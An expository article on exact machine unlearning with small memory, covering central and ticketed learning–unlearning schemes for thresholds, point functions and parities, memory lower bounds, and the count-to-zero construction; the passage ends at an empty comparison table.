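# Ticketed learning–unlearning schemes: exact data deletion with small memory

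## Exact unlearning and the memory it needs

Machine unlearning is the task of removing the influence of particular training examples from a trained model. It is needed when someone withdraws data they contributed, for instance under the "right to be forgotten" in the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation, or when a developer finds poisoned or unlawfully collected material in a training set. The trained model still depends on a record after it is deleted from the database. The obvious remedy is to retrain from scratch on the remaining data, but this takes time and requires keeping every remaining example for as long as deletion requests may arrive.

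Exact unlearning requires the model left after a deletion to have the same distribution as one retrained without the deleted data. *Machine Unlearning as Private Retroactive Algorithms* (Kaplan, Kohen and colleagues, 2026) traces this definition to a 2015 paper by Yinzhi Cao and Junfeng Yang. Meeting it does not guarantee privacy, because somebody who sees the model both before and after a deletion can compare the two. Kaplan and colleagues cite a task on which a few exact deletions unavoidably let an adversary reconstruct almost all of the remaining data.

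Several later methods saved time by using more storage. In 2021, Lucas Bourtoule and colleagues split the training data into parts and trained a separate model on each, so a deletion required retraining only a fraction of the whole. Enayat Ullah and colleagues, in *Machine Unlearning via Algorithmic Stability* (2021), saved the intermediate states of training and a table of which examples each step had used. For T steps with m examples per step and a model of d parameters, this takes on the order of T · max(m, d) machine words, on top of the dataset itself.

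*Ticketed Learning-Unlearning Schemes* (Ghazi, Kamath and colleagues, Conference on Learning Theory, 2023) focuses on how many bits a learner must keep so that it can later delete examples exactly. Its best-known proposal is to give part of the stored information to the contributors as small "tickets".

### The central model

Inputs come from a finite set X, and an example is an input with a label, 0 or 1. Z is the set of all possible examples. A dataset S is a list of n examples, possibly with repeats. The learner must pick its predictor from a concept class H, a fixed set of functions from X to the labels. An empirical risk minimiser (ERM) is a function in H that makes the fewest errors on the dataset, and a dataset often has many ERMs. A dataset is realizable if some function in H labels every example in it correctly. The agnostic case allows any dataset, realizable or not.

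A central scheme consists of two algorithms. Learn takes a dataset S and returns an ERM for S, plus a C-bit string called the central memory, which the paper writes as aux. Unlearn takes only aux and the examples to delete, and must return the same ERM that Learn would have returned on the surviving examples alone. Unless they state otherwise, Ghazi and colleagues require this only for realizable datasets, but it must hold for all of them and for every subset that contributors might ask to delete.

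A central scheme can always store the whole dataset in aux and retrain. This takes n log |Z| bits, with logarithms to base 2. With about 2^32 possible inputs and 2^20 examples, each example takes 33 bits and the dataset takes about 35 million. This scheme is not space-efficient, which would require memory polynomial in log n, log |Z| and log |H|.

The paper acknowledges that its definition is restrictive in three respects. First, the predictor must be an exact ERM, so it cannot make even one error more than the minimum. Second, unlearning must be exact. Third, the definition covers only one training run followed by one deletion request, which may include many examples; a scheme need not handle a second request or new data. Allowing randomness would not loosen the second condition much, because a scheme that only matches the distribution of the retrained predictor can be made deterministic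 by fixing one canonical predictor for each distribution.

On realizable data, nearly all the difficulty comes from requiring unlearning to be exact. A predictor with no errors on S also has no errors on any subset of S, so a learner that ignored every deletion request would still have an ERM for the remaining examples. But retraining on those examples could produce a different ERM, and the difference can reveal that a deleted example was once in S.

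*Why Forget-Only Unlearning Needs Memorization* (Radić, Singhal and Sanyal, 2026) explains when memory is unavoidable. Suppose two datasets leave the learner with the same stored information, but the same deletion request should lead to different predictors. Unlearn receives identical inputs in the two cases, so it must be wrong in at least one. Aux therefore has to distinguish any two datasets for which some deletion request should lead to different predictors, including datasets that ordinary training has no reason to distinguish.

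### Thresholds: a scheme that works

Let X be the numbers from 1 to |X|. The threshold at a labels every input greater than a as 1 and the rest as 0. In a realizable dataset, the inputs with label 0 all lie below the inputs with label 1, and the ERMs are exactly the thresholds from p, the largest input with label 0, to q, one less than the smallest input with label 1.

Any rule for choosing a threshold within the gap gives a correct learner, and Ghazi and colleagues use binary search. The learner first tries the middle threshold of the whole range. It moves up if the threshold lies below p and down if it lies above q, halving the step each time. It stops at the first threshold that lies in the gap, and so makes no errors, and uses that threshold as the predictor. In aux, the learner stores the final threshold and the number of errors that each threshold it tried makes on the dataset.

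With 14 possible inputs, the thresholds run from 0 to 14 and the search starts at 7. Suppose the dataset contains inputs 3 and 5 with label 0, and inputs 6 (twice), 9 and 12 with label 1. The only threshold without errors is 5. The search tries 7, which is too high, steps down by four to 3, which is too low, then steps up by two to 5 and stops. For each threshold on this path, Unlearn counts the errors on the deleted examples and subtracts them from the threshold's error count. It then returns the first threshold whose count has reached zero.

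| Threshold on the path | Errors on the full dataset | Errors after deleting one 6 | Errors after deleting both 6s | Errors after deleting the 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| 3 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 5 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Predictor returned | 5 | 5 | 7 | 3 |

This agrees with retraining because deleting examples from a realizable dataset can widen the gap but never narrow it. A threshold that was too high may become acceptable, but it can't become too low. A fresh search on the surviving examples would therefore make the same turns as the old one, though it might stop sooner, at the first threshold with no remaining errors. The path needs no storage, because only one route through the search leads to any given threshold and Unlearn can compute it from the end point. The scheme also handles a series of deletion requests, which the definition does not require, by subtracting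 again for each request.

The path has at most about log |X| thresholds, and each count takes about log n bits, so the central memory is O(log |X| · log n) bits. For 2^32 inputs and 2^20 examples, it holds up to 32 counts of 21 bits each and a final threshold of 32 bits, which is roughly 700 bits instead of 35 million.

The small memory is largely due to the choice of ERM. The textbook way to fit a threshold is to put the boundary at the leftmost input with label 1, which is just as accurate on the training data as binary search. But each time the leftmost positive input is deleted, the boundary moves to the next one. Radić and colleagues show that such a learner must retain on the order of k log(|X|/n) bits about the dataset to handle up to k deletions, where k is at most n/2, while the boundary point alone takes only log(|X|/n). With the same 2^32 inputs and 2^20 examples, and up to half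 the examples deleted, that is about 6.3 million bits against 12. Binary search needs less memory because its candidate boundaries lie on a grid fixed before any data arrived, and only the few on the search path can ever become the answer.

### Point functions: a class with no cheap central scheme

The point function at a gives label 1 to the input a and label 0 to everything else. Ghazi and colleagues prove that every central scheme for the class of point functions needs memory of order |X| once n is at least of that order, even if the scheme only has to handle realizable datasets and has unlimited computing power. This holds even though the class has only |X| functions, one fewer than the class of thresholds, and specifying one takes log |X| bits.

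The difficulty arises with datasets in which all labels are 0. Each example rules out one point function, so the learner must choose a function at an input that does not occur in the dataset. Deleting an example at input x makes the function at x available again only if no other copy of that example remains. The learner therefore has to record which inputs occurred once and which occurred more than once, which takes one bit per input.

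The proof turns this into a game from communication complexity called the Index problem. Alice holds a string of m bits, and Bob holds a position i and wants the i-th bit. Alice may send Bob one message, but she doesn't know i and he can't send her anything. They may share random coins, and Bob must be right with probability at least 3/4. Ilan Kremer, Noam Nisan and Dana Ron proved in 1999 that Alice's message must have a length of order m, so up to a constant factor, she can do no better than send the whole string.

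Suppose there is a central scheme for point functions with C bits of memory. Alice and Bob can use it to play the game as follows.

1. They take X to be the numbers 1 to m + 1 and use their shared coins to shuffle these at random. The first m inputs in the shuffled order stand for the m positions of the string. The last input is a spare.
2. For each position, Alice puts the corresponding input into a dataset with label 0, one copy if her bit is 0 and two copies if it is 1. The spare does not occur, so the dataset is realizable, and the point function at the spare is its only ERM.
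3. Alice runs Learn and sends Bob aux, which is C bits long.
4. Bob runs Unlearn to delete one copy of the example for position i. He can name this example without seeing the dataset, since at least one copy is certainly there.
5. If the new predictor is the point function at Bob's input, he answers 0. Otherwise he answers 1.

If Alice's bit is 1, a second copy survives the deletion. The point function at Bob's input misclassifies that copy, so it cannot be an ERM, and Bob always correctly answers 1.

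If the bit is 0, Bob has deleted the only copy. The dataset is then missing two inputs, Bob's and the spare, and the point functions at both are ERMs. Because unlearning is exact, the scheme must return whatever Learn would have chosen on the surviving examples, and those examples don't indicate which missing input is the spare. The shuffle makes both assignments equally likely. Bob therefore has probability 1/2 of seeing the point function at his own input and answering correctly.

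Suppose that Learn always picks the smallest missing input, and that 3 and 4 are missing after the deletion. If Bob's input was 3, he gets the point function at 3 and correctly answers 0. If his input was 4 and the spare was 3, he gets the same predictor and wrongly answers 1.

An error rate of one half is too high, but Bob errs only when the bit is 0. Alice and Bob therefore play twice with independent shuffles, and Bob answers 1 only if both rounds give 1. He is now always right when the bit is 1 and right with probability 3/4 when it is 0. Alice has sent 2C bits, so 2C must be of order m, which makes C of order |X|. Her dataset has between m and 2m examples, which explains the condition on n. For smaller datasets, the bound is of order min(n, |X|). The bound can't be improved much, because a table of how often each example occurs takes only O(|X| log n) bits.

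Two changes to the problem each remove the barrier. One is to let the learner output a single function from outside the class, the function that is 0 everywhere. The learner can then return the point function at a whenever an example with input a and label 1 occurs, and the all-zero function otherwise. Aux holds the predictor and the number of copies of the positive example. If a request deletes all of those copies, Unlearn switches to the all-zero function; otherwise it changes nothing. This takes O(log |X| + log n) bits, around 50 in the running example. Ghazi and colleagues interpret this contrast as a separation between proper learning, in which the predictor must belong to the class, and improper learning, in which it may come from outside.

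The other change is to forbid repeated examples. When an example with label 0 is deleted, the learner then knows without further information that its input is free, meaning that the input no longer occurs with label 0. The learner returns the point function at the positive input if there is one, and otherwise the one at the smallest free input. It stores its predictor and the smallest free input, plus one bit that records whether a positive example exists. After a deletion, the smallest free input is either the stored one or the smallest input among the deleted examples with label 0. The published proof leaves out the extra bit, and without it the scheme can fail. If input 1 has label 0 and input 2 has label 1, both stored numbers equal 2, just as they would if no positive example existed. Deleting the first example then produces the point function at 1, which is wrong about the remaining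 example. With the bit, the memory is 2 log |X| + 1.

The number of functions in a class evidently does not predict how much memory the class needs. *The Space Complexity of Learning-Unlearning Algorithms (extended abstract)* (Cherapanamjeri, Garg and colleagues, 2025) gives a lower bound on the central memory in terms of a different measure, the eluder dimension, for the related task of checking whether the examples left after deletion are realizable.

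### Thresholds on agnostic data

The binary-search scheme depends on realizability, which ensures that a deletion only widens the gap. Without it, deleting one or two examples can move the best threshold to a distant part of the range. Ghazi and colleagues show that a central scheme valid for all datasets needs memory of order min(n, |X|), even for thresholds.

Alice again encodes m bits, using a block of four consecutive inputs for each bit. She labels the four inputs 1, 0, 1, 0 to encode a 0, and 1, 1, 0, 0 to encode a 1. The first and last examples are the same in both cases, so Bob can ask for their deletion without knowing the bit.

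As the threshold moves from left to right, the number of errors rises by one at each input with label 1 and falls by one at each input with label 0. Over a complete block, the number rises and falls back to its starting value without going below it, whichever bit the block encodes. When the outer examples of one block are deleted, the labels 0, 1 remain if the bit is 0, and the number of errors drops by one between them. No other threshold has so few errors, so the one in the middle of this block is the only ERM. If the bit is 1, the labels 1, 0 remain, the number of errors rises between them, and the same threshold is not an ERM.

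Bob reads the bit off the new predictor with certainty. He can restart from the same aux for each of the other blocks and recover Alice's entire string. Different strings therefore need different values of aux, so aux must be at least m bits long. This argument doesn't need a theorem about the Index problem. Alice uses 4m examples, so 2^20 examples require at least 262,144 bits of central memory, compared with about 700 for realizable data.

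In this argument, Bob needs only that the new predictor is an ERM for the surviving examples. It doesn't have to match the result of retraining exactly, so the same bound applies to a scheme that can return any ERM.

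## Tickets and mergeable concept classes

The lower bounds for point functions and agnostic thresholds apply when the learner must store everything Unlearn will need. According to Radić and colleagues, either the learner preserves enough information for future deletions, or Unlearn must get it from another source. In Ghazi and colleagues' ticketed model, the people who request deletion supply this information.

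Learn takes a dataset of n examples and returns an ERM, a central memory aux of C_s bits, and n tickets of C_t bits each. The learner sends each ticket to the contributor of its example and keeps no copy. Contributors who want an example deleted send it back with its ticket. Unlearn then takes the deleted examples, their tickets and aux as input. The other requirements are the same as in the central model, including the limit to a single request. To be space-efficient, a ticketed scheme must keep both C_s and C_t within the polynomial bound.

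The new predictor depends on the surviving examples, but their contributors still hold the tickets for them. Each ticket therefore has to describe the rest of the dataset in a few bits, so that the tickets for any group of deleted examples contain enough information about the surviving ones to compute the new predictor.

### Encodings that can be merged

Ghazi and colleagues solve this for classes whose datasets have short summaries that combine easily. They call a concept class C-bit mergeable if three functions exist:

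- Encode turns any dataset into C bits, regardless of the order of the examples.
- Decode turns the encoding of a realizable dataset into an ERM for it.
- Merge takes the encodings of two datasets S₁ and S₂ and returns the encoding of the combined dataset, provided that the combined dataset is realizable.

Merge has to work without seeing the data. In symbols, Merge(Encode(S₁), Encode(S₂)) = Encode(S₁ ∪ S₂), where the union keeps repeated examples.

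For thresholds, Encode can return the largest input with label 0, or 0 if there is none. Decode returns the threshold at that number, and Merge takes the larger of two numbers. With about 2^32 possible inputs, an encoding takes 32 bits.

This learner mirrors the textbook one, so without tickets it would need just as much central memory to support deletions. The encoding is short because it supports only additions. Merging 7 and 9 gives 9, but the largest 0-labelled input left after 9 is deleted can't be recovered from 9 alone.

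Parities are another mergeable class. Inputs are strings of d bits, and each function corresponds to a d-bit string w that marks some positions. The label is 1 if the input has an odd number of ones at the marked positions. Each labelled example gives a linear equation that w must satisfy. Encode returns the set of all solutions, which takes O(d²) bits to describe, and Merge intersects two such sets. Decode returns the solution that comes first in dictionary order. For d = 3, the example (110, 1) allows w to be 010, 011, 100 or 101, and the example (011, 0) allows 000, 011, 100 or 111. Merging leaves 011 and 100, and Decode returns 011. Since d equals log |X|, an encoding of O(d²) bits is space-efficient.

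The broadest family in the paper is the intersection-closed classes. A class is intersection-closed if, for any two of its functions, it also contains the function that gives label 1 exactly where both of them do. Thresholds have this property, as do products of thresholds, where an input is a list of numbers and gets label 1 if every number exceeds its own threshold. Encode returns the function in the class that gives label 1 to all the positive examples and to as few other inputs as possible. *PAC Learning with Improvements* (2025) describes the corresponding learner, the closure algorithm, which ignores negative examples. The encoding is short because at most d of the positive examples are needed to determine the function, where d is the class's VC dimension, the size of the largest set of inputs that the class can label in every possible way. The encoding therefore takes about d log |X|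 bits.

The paper's appendix wrongly defines Merge as the intersection of the two encoded functions, which fails even for thresholds. Suppose one dataset has a positive example at 5 and the other has one at 3, so the encodings are the thresholds at 4 and at 2. Their intersection is the threshold at 4, which gives input 3 the label 0. Merge must instead return the smallest function in the class that gives label 1 wherever either encoded function does, which here is the threshold at 2. This function can be found from the two encodings alone, and any function in the class that fits all the positive examples must contain both encoded functions. This change makes the class mergeable and does not lengthen the encodings.

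Point functions are not mergeable with short encodings, so they need a different method.

*The Space Complexity of Learning-Unlearning Algorithms* (Cherapanamjeri, Garg and colleagues, 2025) adapts mergeability to checking whether the surviving examples are realizable. Decode then answers yes or no, and Merge must also work when the two datasets contradict each other. The paper shows that this form of mergeability is essentially equivalent to compressing the version space, the set of all functions in the class that fit the data. For thresholds, storing two examples is enough: the largest input with label 0 and the smallest with label 1. Such a compression also suffices in the central model if examples are only added, but central schemes that handle deletions need memory linear in n for the same task.

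### A tree of encodings

Ghazi and colleagues construct a ticketed scheme for every C-bit mergeable class, with log |H| bits of central memory and tickets of O(C log n) bits. The learner arranges the examples as the leaves of a binary tree and computes an encoding for the examples under each node. For example, if a threshold dataset consists of (3,0), (7,0), (12,1), (5,0), (9,0), (8,0), (15,1) and (2,0), in that order, the largest input with label 0 is 9, so Learn returns the threshold at 9.

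The path from the root of the tree to the fifth leaf passes through the node for examples 5 to 8 and then the node for examples 5 and 6. The fifth ticket contains the position 5 and the encodings of the three branches off this path: 7 for examples 1 to 4, 2 for examples 7 and 8, and 8 for example 6. Together, these branches contain every example except the fifth. If the contributor of the fifth example, (9,0), deletes it, Unlearn merges 7, 2 and 8 and returns the threshold at 8, as retraining would.

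When a request includes several examples, some of the encodings in their tickets cover other deleted examples. Unlearn ignores these and uses the largest branches that contain no deleted example.

| Deleted examples | Branches that Unlearn uses | Their encodings | New threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| (9,0) | 1–4, 6, 7–8 | 7, 8, 2 | 8 |
| (9,0) and (8,0) | 1–4, 7–8 | 7, 2 | 7 |
| (7,0), (9,0) and (8,0) | 1, 3–4, 7–8 | 3, 5, 2 | 5 |

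The tickets always suffice. If a branch contains no deleted example but its parent node has one below it, that deleted example must lie in the neighbouring branch. The path to it therefore turns away from the first branch at the parent node, and the example's ticket contains the first branch's encoding. Branches of this kind don't overlap, and together they cover all the surviving examples, so merging their encodings gives the encoding of the surviving dataset. Decode then turns this into a predictor. Learn would decode the same encoding if it started from scratch, even if it arranged the surviving examples in a different tree, because Encode doesn't depend on their order.

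The central memory contains only the original predictor, which Unlearn needs only when the request is empty. For 2^20 examples and about 2^32 inputs, a ticket consists of 20 encodings of 32 bits each and a 20-bit position, for a total of 660 bits. The published proof counts one encoding too few, which would give 628 bits. The paper's illustration uses the correct count, with three encodings for eight examples.

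### Layers instead of a tree

A second construction yields smaller tickets when a few examples can represent a whole dataset. A compression of a dataset is a subset of at most K examples that has the same encoding as the whole and remains a compression if any example outside it is deleted. For thresholds, K = 1 is enough, because the 0-labelled example with the largest input determines the encoding. For parities, K = d is enough, and for intersection-closed classes K is the VC dimension.

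Learn takes a compression of the dataset as the first layer, then a compression of the remaining examples as the second layer, and so on. The ticket for an example contains its layer number and all the examples in that layer and the next. Each ticket takes 2K log |Z| + log n bits. With 33 bits per example and 20 bits for the layer number, a threshold ticket takes 2 × 33 + 20 = 86 bits.

In the dataset above, each layer contains one example: (9,0), (8,0), (7,0), (5,0), (3,0) and (2,0), in that order. The examples with label 1 never affect the encoding and belong to no layer, so their tickets only need to record this.

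Unlearn finds the first layer from which nothing has been deleted. Every earlier layer has lost at least one example, and the tickets of those examples contain all the layers up to and including the intact one. Unlearn encodes the surviving examples in these layers and decodes the result. For instance, deleting (9,0) and (7,0) makes the second layer the first intact one, and the new threshold is 8. This is correct because the intact layer is a compression of everything that was in it or below it, and remains one whatever else is deleted from below, so the examples further down can't change the encoding.

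The published proof does not cover the case where the first layer is intact. If only (8,0) is deleted, its ticket contains the second and third layers but not the first. But the original predictor is still correct, so Unlearn can return it from the central memory.

### Thresholds on agnostic data

Neither construction works for data that no threshold fits, because the largest 0-labelled input may be far from the best threshold. Ghazi and colleagues give a separate ticketed scheme for this case. No space-efficient central scheme exists for this task, so tickets can do more than central memory.

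The leaves of the tree are now the possible inputs instead of the examples, so each branch covers an interval of inputs. Among the thresholds in or at the edge of each interval, Learn finds the one that makes the fewest errors on the full dataset, choosing the smallest if there is a tie. An example's ticket contains these thresholds and their error counts for all the intervals that branch off the path from the root to its input.

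Deleting an example outside an interval changes the error count of every threshold in the interval by the same amount. So if an interval contains no deleted examples, its best threshold stays the same. Unlearn only has to subtract the errors that these best thresholds made on the deleted examples and compare the results.

Suppose there are eight possible inputs, and the dataset has label 0 at 2, 4 and 7 and label 1 at 3, 5 and 8. The thresholds at 2, 4 and 7 each make two errors, and Learn returns the smallest. The ticket for (5,1) covers three intervals:

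| Interval | Best threshold | Errors on the full dataset | Errors after deleting (5,1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–4 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 6 | 5 | 3 | 2 |
| 7–8 | 7 | 2 | 1 |

The deletion moves the predictor from 2 to 7.

The scheme needs a small correction when a deletion request includes two neighbouring inputs, because the threshold between them may then belong to no intact interval. Compare a dataset containing (5,0), (5,1) and (6,0) with one containing (5,1) and two copies of (6,0). The published scheme issues the same tickets for (5,1) and (6,0) in both cases. But deleting these two examples leaves (5,0) in the first dataset, which requires the threshold at 5, and (6,0) in the second, which requires the threshold at 6. Adding the error counts of the two thresholds on either side of its input to each ticket fixes the problem. Each ticket then takes about 1,700 bits for 2^20 examples and 2^32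 inputs, and the central memory is still 32 bits.

### Storage, leaks and lost tickets

Tickets don't reduce the total amount of storage. For realizable thresholds with 2^20 examples and about 2^32 inputs, the figures are as follows.

| Method | Central memory, bits | Each ticket, bits | All storage, bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep the dataset | 35 million | none | 35 million |
| Tree tickets | 32 | 660 | 692 million |
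| Layer tickets | 32 | 86 | 90 million |
| Binary search without tickets | about 700 | none | about 700 |

The tree tickets together take up 20 times as much space as the dataset, and the layer tickets 2.6 times as much. Ghazi and colleagues acknowledge that the total grows linearly with n, but write that the gain is that no single party has to store much. This gain is slight for realizable thresholds, because the binary-search scheme already needs so little memory. Tickets matter more for a task like agnostic thresholds.

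Handing out information about the dataset also has drawbacks. The limit to one request comes from the paper, but the other problems described here are inferred from its constructions.

A contributor can learn other people's data from a ticket without ever requesting a deletion. The fifth ticket in the tree contains 8, the encoding of the sixth example alone, so anyone who knows how the scheme works can infer that the sixth example is (8,0). If the neighbouring example has label 1, its encoding is 0, which reveals the label but not the input. Layer tickets reveal more, since they contain complete examples from the next layer.

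Ghazi and colleagues call the tickets "encrypted" in their abstract, but the paper specifies no encryption. It defines a ticket as a plain string of bits, and its constructions use no keys. The learner could add encryption by keeping one secret key of perhaps 256 bits in central memory and decrypting the tickets when they come back. It would also need a way to detect tampering, because if the fifth contributor changed the 8 in the ticket to 11, Unlearn would return the threshold at 11.

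Tickets would go out of date even if they were encrypted. After (9,0) is deleted, the sixth ticket still contains the encodings 7, 2 and 9. If the sixth contributor then asks to delete (8,0), Unlearn merges these numbers and returns the threshold at 9 instead of the correct 7. The second deletion thus restores the influence of the first deleted example. Each of the seven remaining tickets has one encoding that covers the fifth example, and in this dataset that encoding is always 9. The scheme still meets the definition of exact unlearning, because the definition concerns only the predictor.

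The tree could support further requests in at least two ways. The learner could keep every ticket it gets back and treat all requests so far as one large request. In the example, the fifth and sixth tickets together give the correct threshold of 7. But the central memory would grow by 660 bits per deletion. Alternatively, the learner could use the returned ticket to recompute the encodings on the path to the deleted example and send them to all remaining contributors, each of whom would replace one number. With 2^20 examples, this means sending 20 encodings to about a million people after each request. The binary-search scheme doesn't have this problem.

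A lost ticket affects only its owner, because Unlearn uses only the tickets of deleted examples. If the fifth contributor loses the ticket, the learner still has the threshold, 9, but can't compute that it should move to 8. The sixth contributor could help, since the sixth ticket contains the same encodings of the larger branches and the sixth example supplies the missing 8. Without such help, the learner can't delete the fifth example unless it has kept a copy of the ticket or the training data. To be able to withdraw an example, a contributor may therefore have to keep a small file safe for as long as the model is in use.

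## The count-to-zero problem and the smallest tickets

The tickets in the tree and layer schemes grow with the number of examples n, since each contains a position or a layer number of log n bits. Ghazi and colleagues obtain far smaller tickets for some classes by isolating a small task that recurs in exact deletion, which they call count-to-zero. The task is to tell from a deletion request alone whether any example is left.

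Ayush Sekhari, one of the paper's authors, posed the task as a puzzle in an April 2026 talk. Everyone in a room holds a ticket. Some people leave, and each hands a ticket to a guard at the door, who never knew how many people were inside. Can the guard tell whether anyone remains?

An easy solution is to write the total number of people, n, on every ticket. The guard counts the returned tickets and compares the count with n. This takes about log n bits per ticket, or 20 bits for a million people. But the guard sees all the returned tickets together, so the information about n can be spread across them.

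### Collections that never contain one another

Suppose the guard and the ticket issuer agree in advance on collections Q₁, Q₂, Q₃ and so on, where Q_m consists of m symbols, possibly with repeats. If there are m people, they receive the symbols in Q_m, one each. When k people leave, the guard compares their tickets with Q_k and concludes that the room is empty if the two match exactly.

If everyone has left, the k returned tickets form Q_k. The check can fail only if people remain and the returned tickets still form Q_k. Those tickets came from a larger collection Q_m, so Q_m would have to contain Q_k. The method therefore works whenever no collection on the list contains another. A list with this property is a Sperner family, and Ghazi and colleagues call it size-indexing if it has one collection of each size. The learner also keeps one bit in central memory to record whether there was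 anyone at the start, which it needs when nobody leaves.

Two symbols are enough for groups of 4 to 8 people. A group of m gets 8 − m tickets marked 1 and 2m − 8 tickets marked 2.

| People | Tickets marked 1 | Tickets marked 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 4 | 0 |
| 5 | 3 | 2 |
| 6 | 2 | 4 |
| 7 | 1 | 6 |
| 8 | 0 | 8 |

Each collection has fewer 1s than every smaller collection, so it can't contain any of them. Suppose that six people are in the room and five leave. The five hold at most two 1s between them, but Q₅ has three, so the guard knows that someone is still inside, whichever person stayed.

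No family that uses two symbols can do better than this. If the smallest collection has p ones and q twos, any later collection must have fewer than p ones or fewer than q twos. Two later collections can't have the same number of ones or the same number of twos, because the larger would then contain the smaller. There can therefore be at most p + q later collections, so a family that starts at size 4 must end by size 8.

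For larger groups, the issuer can use two new symbols for each doubling of size, with one pair for 8 to 16, another for 16 to 32, and so on. Collections with different symbols never contain each other. Sizes up to 2^20 take 39 symbols, so each symbol fits in 6 bits. In general there are about 2 log n symbols, so a ticket needs about log log n bits.

### Reusing the symbols

The tickets shrink further if every doubling reuses the symbols 1 and 2, and two extra symbols, 3 and 4, show which doubling applies. For sizes 4 to 16, exactly two tickets are 3s or 4s, and the rest come from two-symbol families like the one above.

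| People | Tickets marked 3 | Tickets marked 4 | Number of 1s and 2s |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4–5 | 2 | 0 | 2–3 |
| 6–9 | 1 | 1 | 4–7 |
| 10–16 | 0 | 2 | 8–14 |

Collections in the same row differ in their 1s and 2s, which come from a single Sperner family. Between rows, the larger collection always has fewer 3s. For example, the collection for six people has four 1s, a 3 and a 4. The collection for ten people has eight 1s and two 4s but no 3, so it doesn't contain the collection for six.

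This becomes much more powerful at larger sizes. If the range starts at 32, thirty tickets can be 3s or 4s, and the split between them can distinguish 31 doublings, so four symbols cover all sizes from 32 to 2^32. In a dataset of 2^20 examples, 30 tickets would be 1s, 12 would be 3s, 18 would be 4s and the other 1,048,516 would be 2s.

Ghazi and colleagues repeat the step, using each additional pair of symbols to distinguish the ranges of the previous construction. From a suitable starting size T, two symbols reach 2T, four reach 2^T, and six reach an exponential tower of T twos (2^2^...^2). Their proof gives the inner families the wrong index. In the last row of the table above, that index would supply 1s and 2s only for totals of 6 to 12, but the row requires 8 to 14. Families with the right ranges also exist, so the result still holds.

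### The inverse Ackermann function

The ranges grow according to a sequence of functions that starts with A₁(t) = 2t. Each later function Aᵣ₊₁(t) is defined by starting with 2 and applying Aᵣ t − 1 times. So A₂(t) is 2^t, and A₃(t) is a tower of exponents made of t twos. The paper defines the Ackermann function α(t) as Aₜ(t).

| t | α(t) |
|---|---|
| 1 | 2 |
| 2 | 4 |
| 3 | 16 |
| 4 | a tower of 65,536 twos |

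This function eventually outgrows every primitive recursive function, meaning every function that a program can compute if the number of rounds in each loop is fixed before the loop starts. The inverse, α⁻¹(n), is the smallest t for which n is less than α(t). It equals 3 for 4 to 15 examples and 4 for any larger dataset that could exist.

To cover every possible size, Ghazi and colleagues give each value t of the inverse its own symbols, on the order of t² of them. The full alphabet then has on the order of α⁻¹(n)³ symbols, so each ticket takes O(log α⁻¹(n)) bits. In practice, 13 symbols are enough, so a ticket takes 4 bits. One symbol covers size 1, two cover each of the ranges 2–3, 4–7 and 8–15, and six cover everything from 16 up to a tower of 16 twos.

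For a million people, each ticket saves about 16 bits compared with writing down n. The saving depends on there being only one deletion request. To handle a second, the guard would have to remember how many people left the first time, which takes up to log n bits. With that much memory, the guard could have stored n at the start and needed no tickets. The construction is more useful inside schemes that would otherwise have to keep many separate counts.

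### Point functions

The class of point functions is such a case, and mergeable encodings can't help with it. Ghazi and colleagues prove that any such encoding needs on the order of |X| bits, using a variant of the Index game in which Bob adds examples instead of deleting one. Alice builds a dataset containing only the inputs at positions where her bit is 1, each with label 0, and sends Bob its encoding. Bob encodes a dataset with label 0 at every position except his own, merges the two encodings and decodes the result.

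The spare input is always missing from the combined dataset, and Bob's input is missing only if Alice's bit for it is 0. The rest of the argument is the same as in the central model.

The ticketed scheme avoids encodings and runs count-to-zero separately for each input. If m examples share an input, each one's ticket is a symbol from the collection of size m. Learn chooses its predictor and fills the central memory as the central scheme does for datasets without repeats, using the smallest free input when there is no positive example.

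Suppose that input 2 occurs twice with label 0, inputs 1 and 3 occur once each with label 0, and input 4 is free. The predictor is the point function at 4. Let Q₁ be a single ticket marked 0 and Q₂ a pair of tickets marked 1. If one contributor deletes a copy of input 2, the returned ticket is marked 1. This doesn't match Q₁, so another copy must remain, and Unlearn doesn't change the predictor. If both contributors delete their copies, the tickets match Q₂ and the predictor becomes the point function at 2. The contributors thus hold the information about repeats that a central scheme would have to store.

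Each count-to-zero problem normally has its own bit in central memory, which would again add up to |X| bits. But the bit matters only when a request contains no example with that input. Every input below the smallest free one has examples, so Unlearn can skip any of these inputs that don't appear in the request. If all copies of a positive example are deleted, Unlearn searches the same inputs for a new free one. For 2^32 possible inputs, the central memory is 65 bits and each ticket is 4 bits.

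### Minimum values and thresholds

Another building block tracks the smallest number in a dataset. The central memory holds the current minimum. The ticket for a number contains the next larger number in the dataset and a count-to-zero symbol for the copies of that number. If the dataset is 3, 3, 5, 8 and both 3s are deleted, their symbols show that no 3 is left, and their tickets give 5 as the new minimum. If the 5 is then deleted, its ticket gives 8 as the next minimum. Like layer tickets, these tickets reveal somebody else's data, in this case the next value.

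For products of d thresholds, the learner runs this scheme on each coordinate of the positive examples and sets each threshold to one less than that coordinate's minimum. With positive examples at (3, 9), (5, 4) and (8, 6), the minima are 3 and 4, so the thresholds are 2 and 3. Deleting (5, 4) raises the second minimum to 6 and the second threshold to 5. Negative examples never affect the predictor and need no tickets. With two coordinates of 16 bits each, a ticket takes about 40 bits, compared with 152 for layer tickets and about 660 for tree tickets with 2^20 examples.

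One can also test whether the remaining examples fit a one-dimensional threshold by running this scheme on the inputs with label 1 and a similar scheme for the largest input on those with label 0.

For one-dimensional thresholds on realizable data, Ghazi and colleagues remove the ticket size's dependence on |X|. They return to binary search, where Unlearn must determine which thresholds on the search path still make errors. Running count-to-zero on each threshold's errors would work, but one example can be an error for nearly every threshold on the path, so its ticket would need a symbol for each of them.

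Instead, the learner cuts the range of inputs at the thresholds on the path and runs count-to-zero on each piece. A threshold on the path makes no errors exactly when no examples remain between it and the final threshold. In the earlier example with 14 inputs, the search tried 7, 3 and 5. One piece, inputs 4 and 5, contains the example at 5. The other, inputs 6 and 7, contains the two examples at 6. Deleting one of the examples at 6 still leaves the other in that piece, so the predictor stays at 5. Deleting both empties the piece, which makes 7 acceptable again.

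Every example lies in at most one piece and gets at most one symbol. The central memory holds the final threshold and one bit per piece, about 64 bits in total for 2^32 inputs. Binary search alone needs about 700 bits, so for this class the tickets reduce central memory by a few hundred bits but require a million people to store 4 bits each.

The paper compares ticket sizes as follows, where N is the number of possible inputs |X|. The central memory is O(log |H|) in every case.

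| Class | Tree tickets | Layer tickets | Count-to-zero tickets |
|---|---|---|---|
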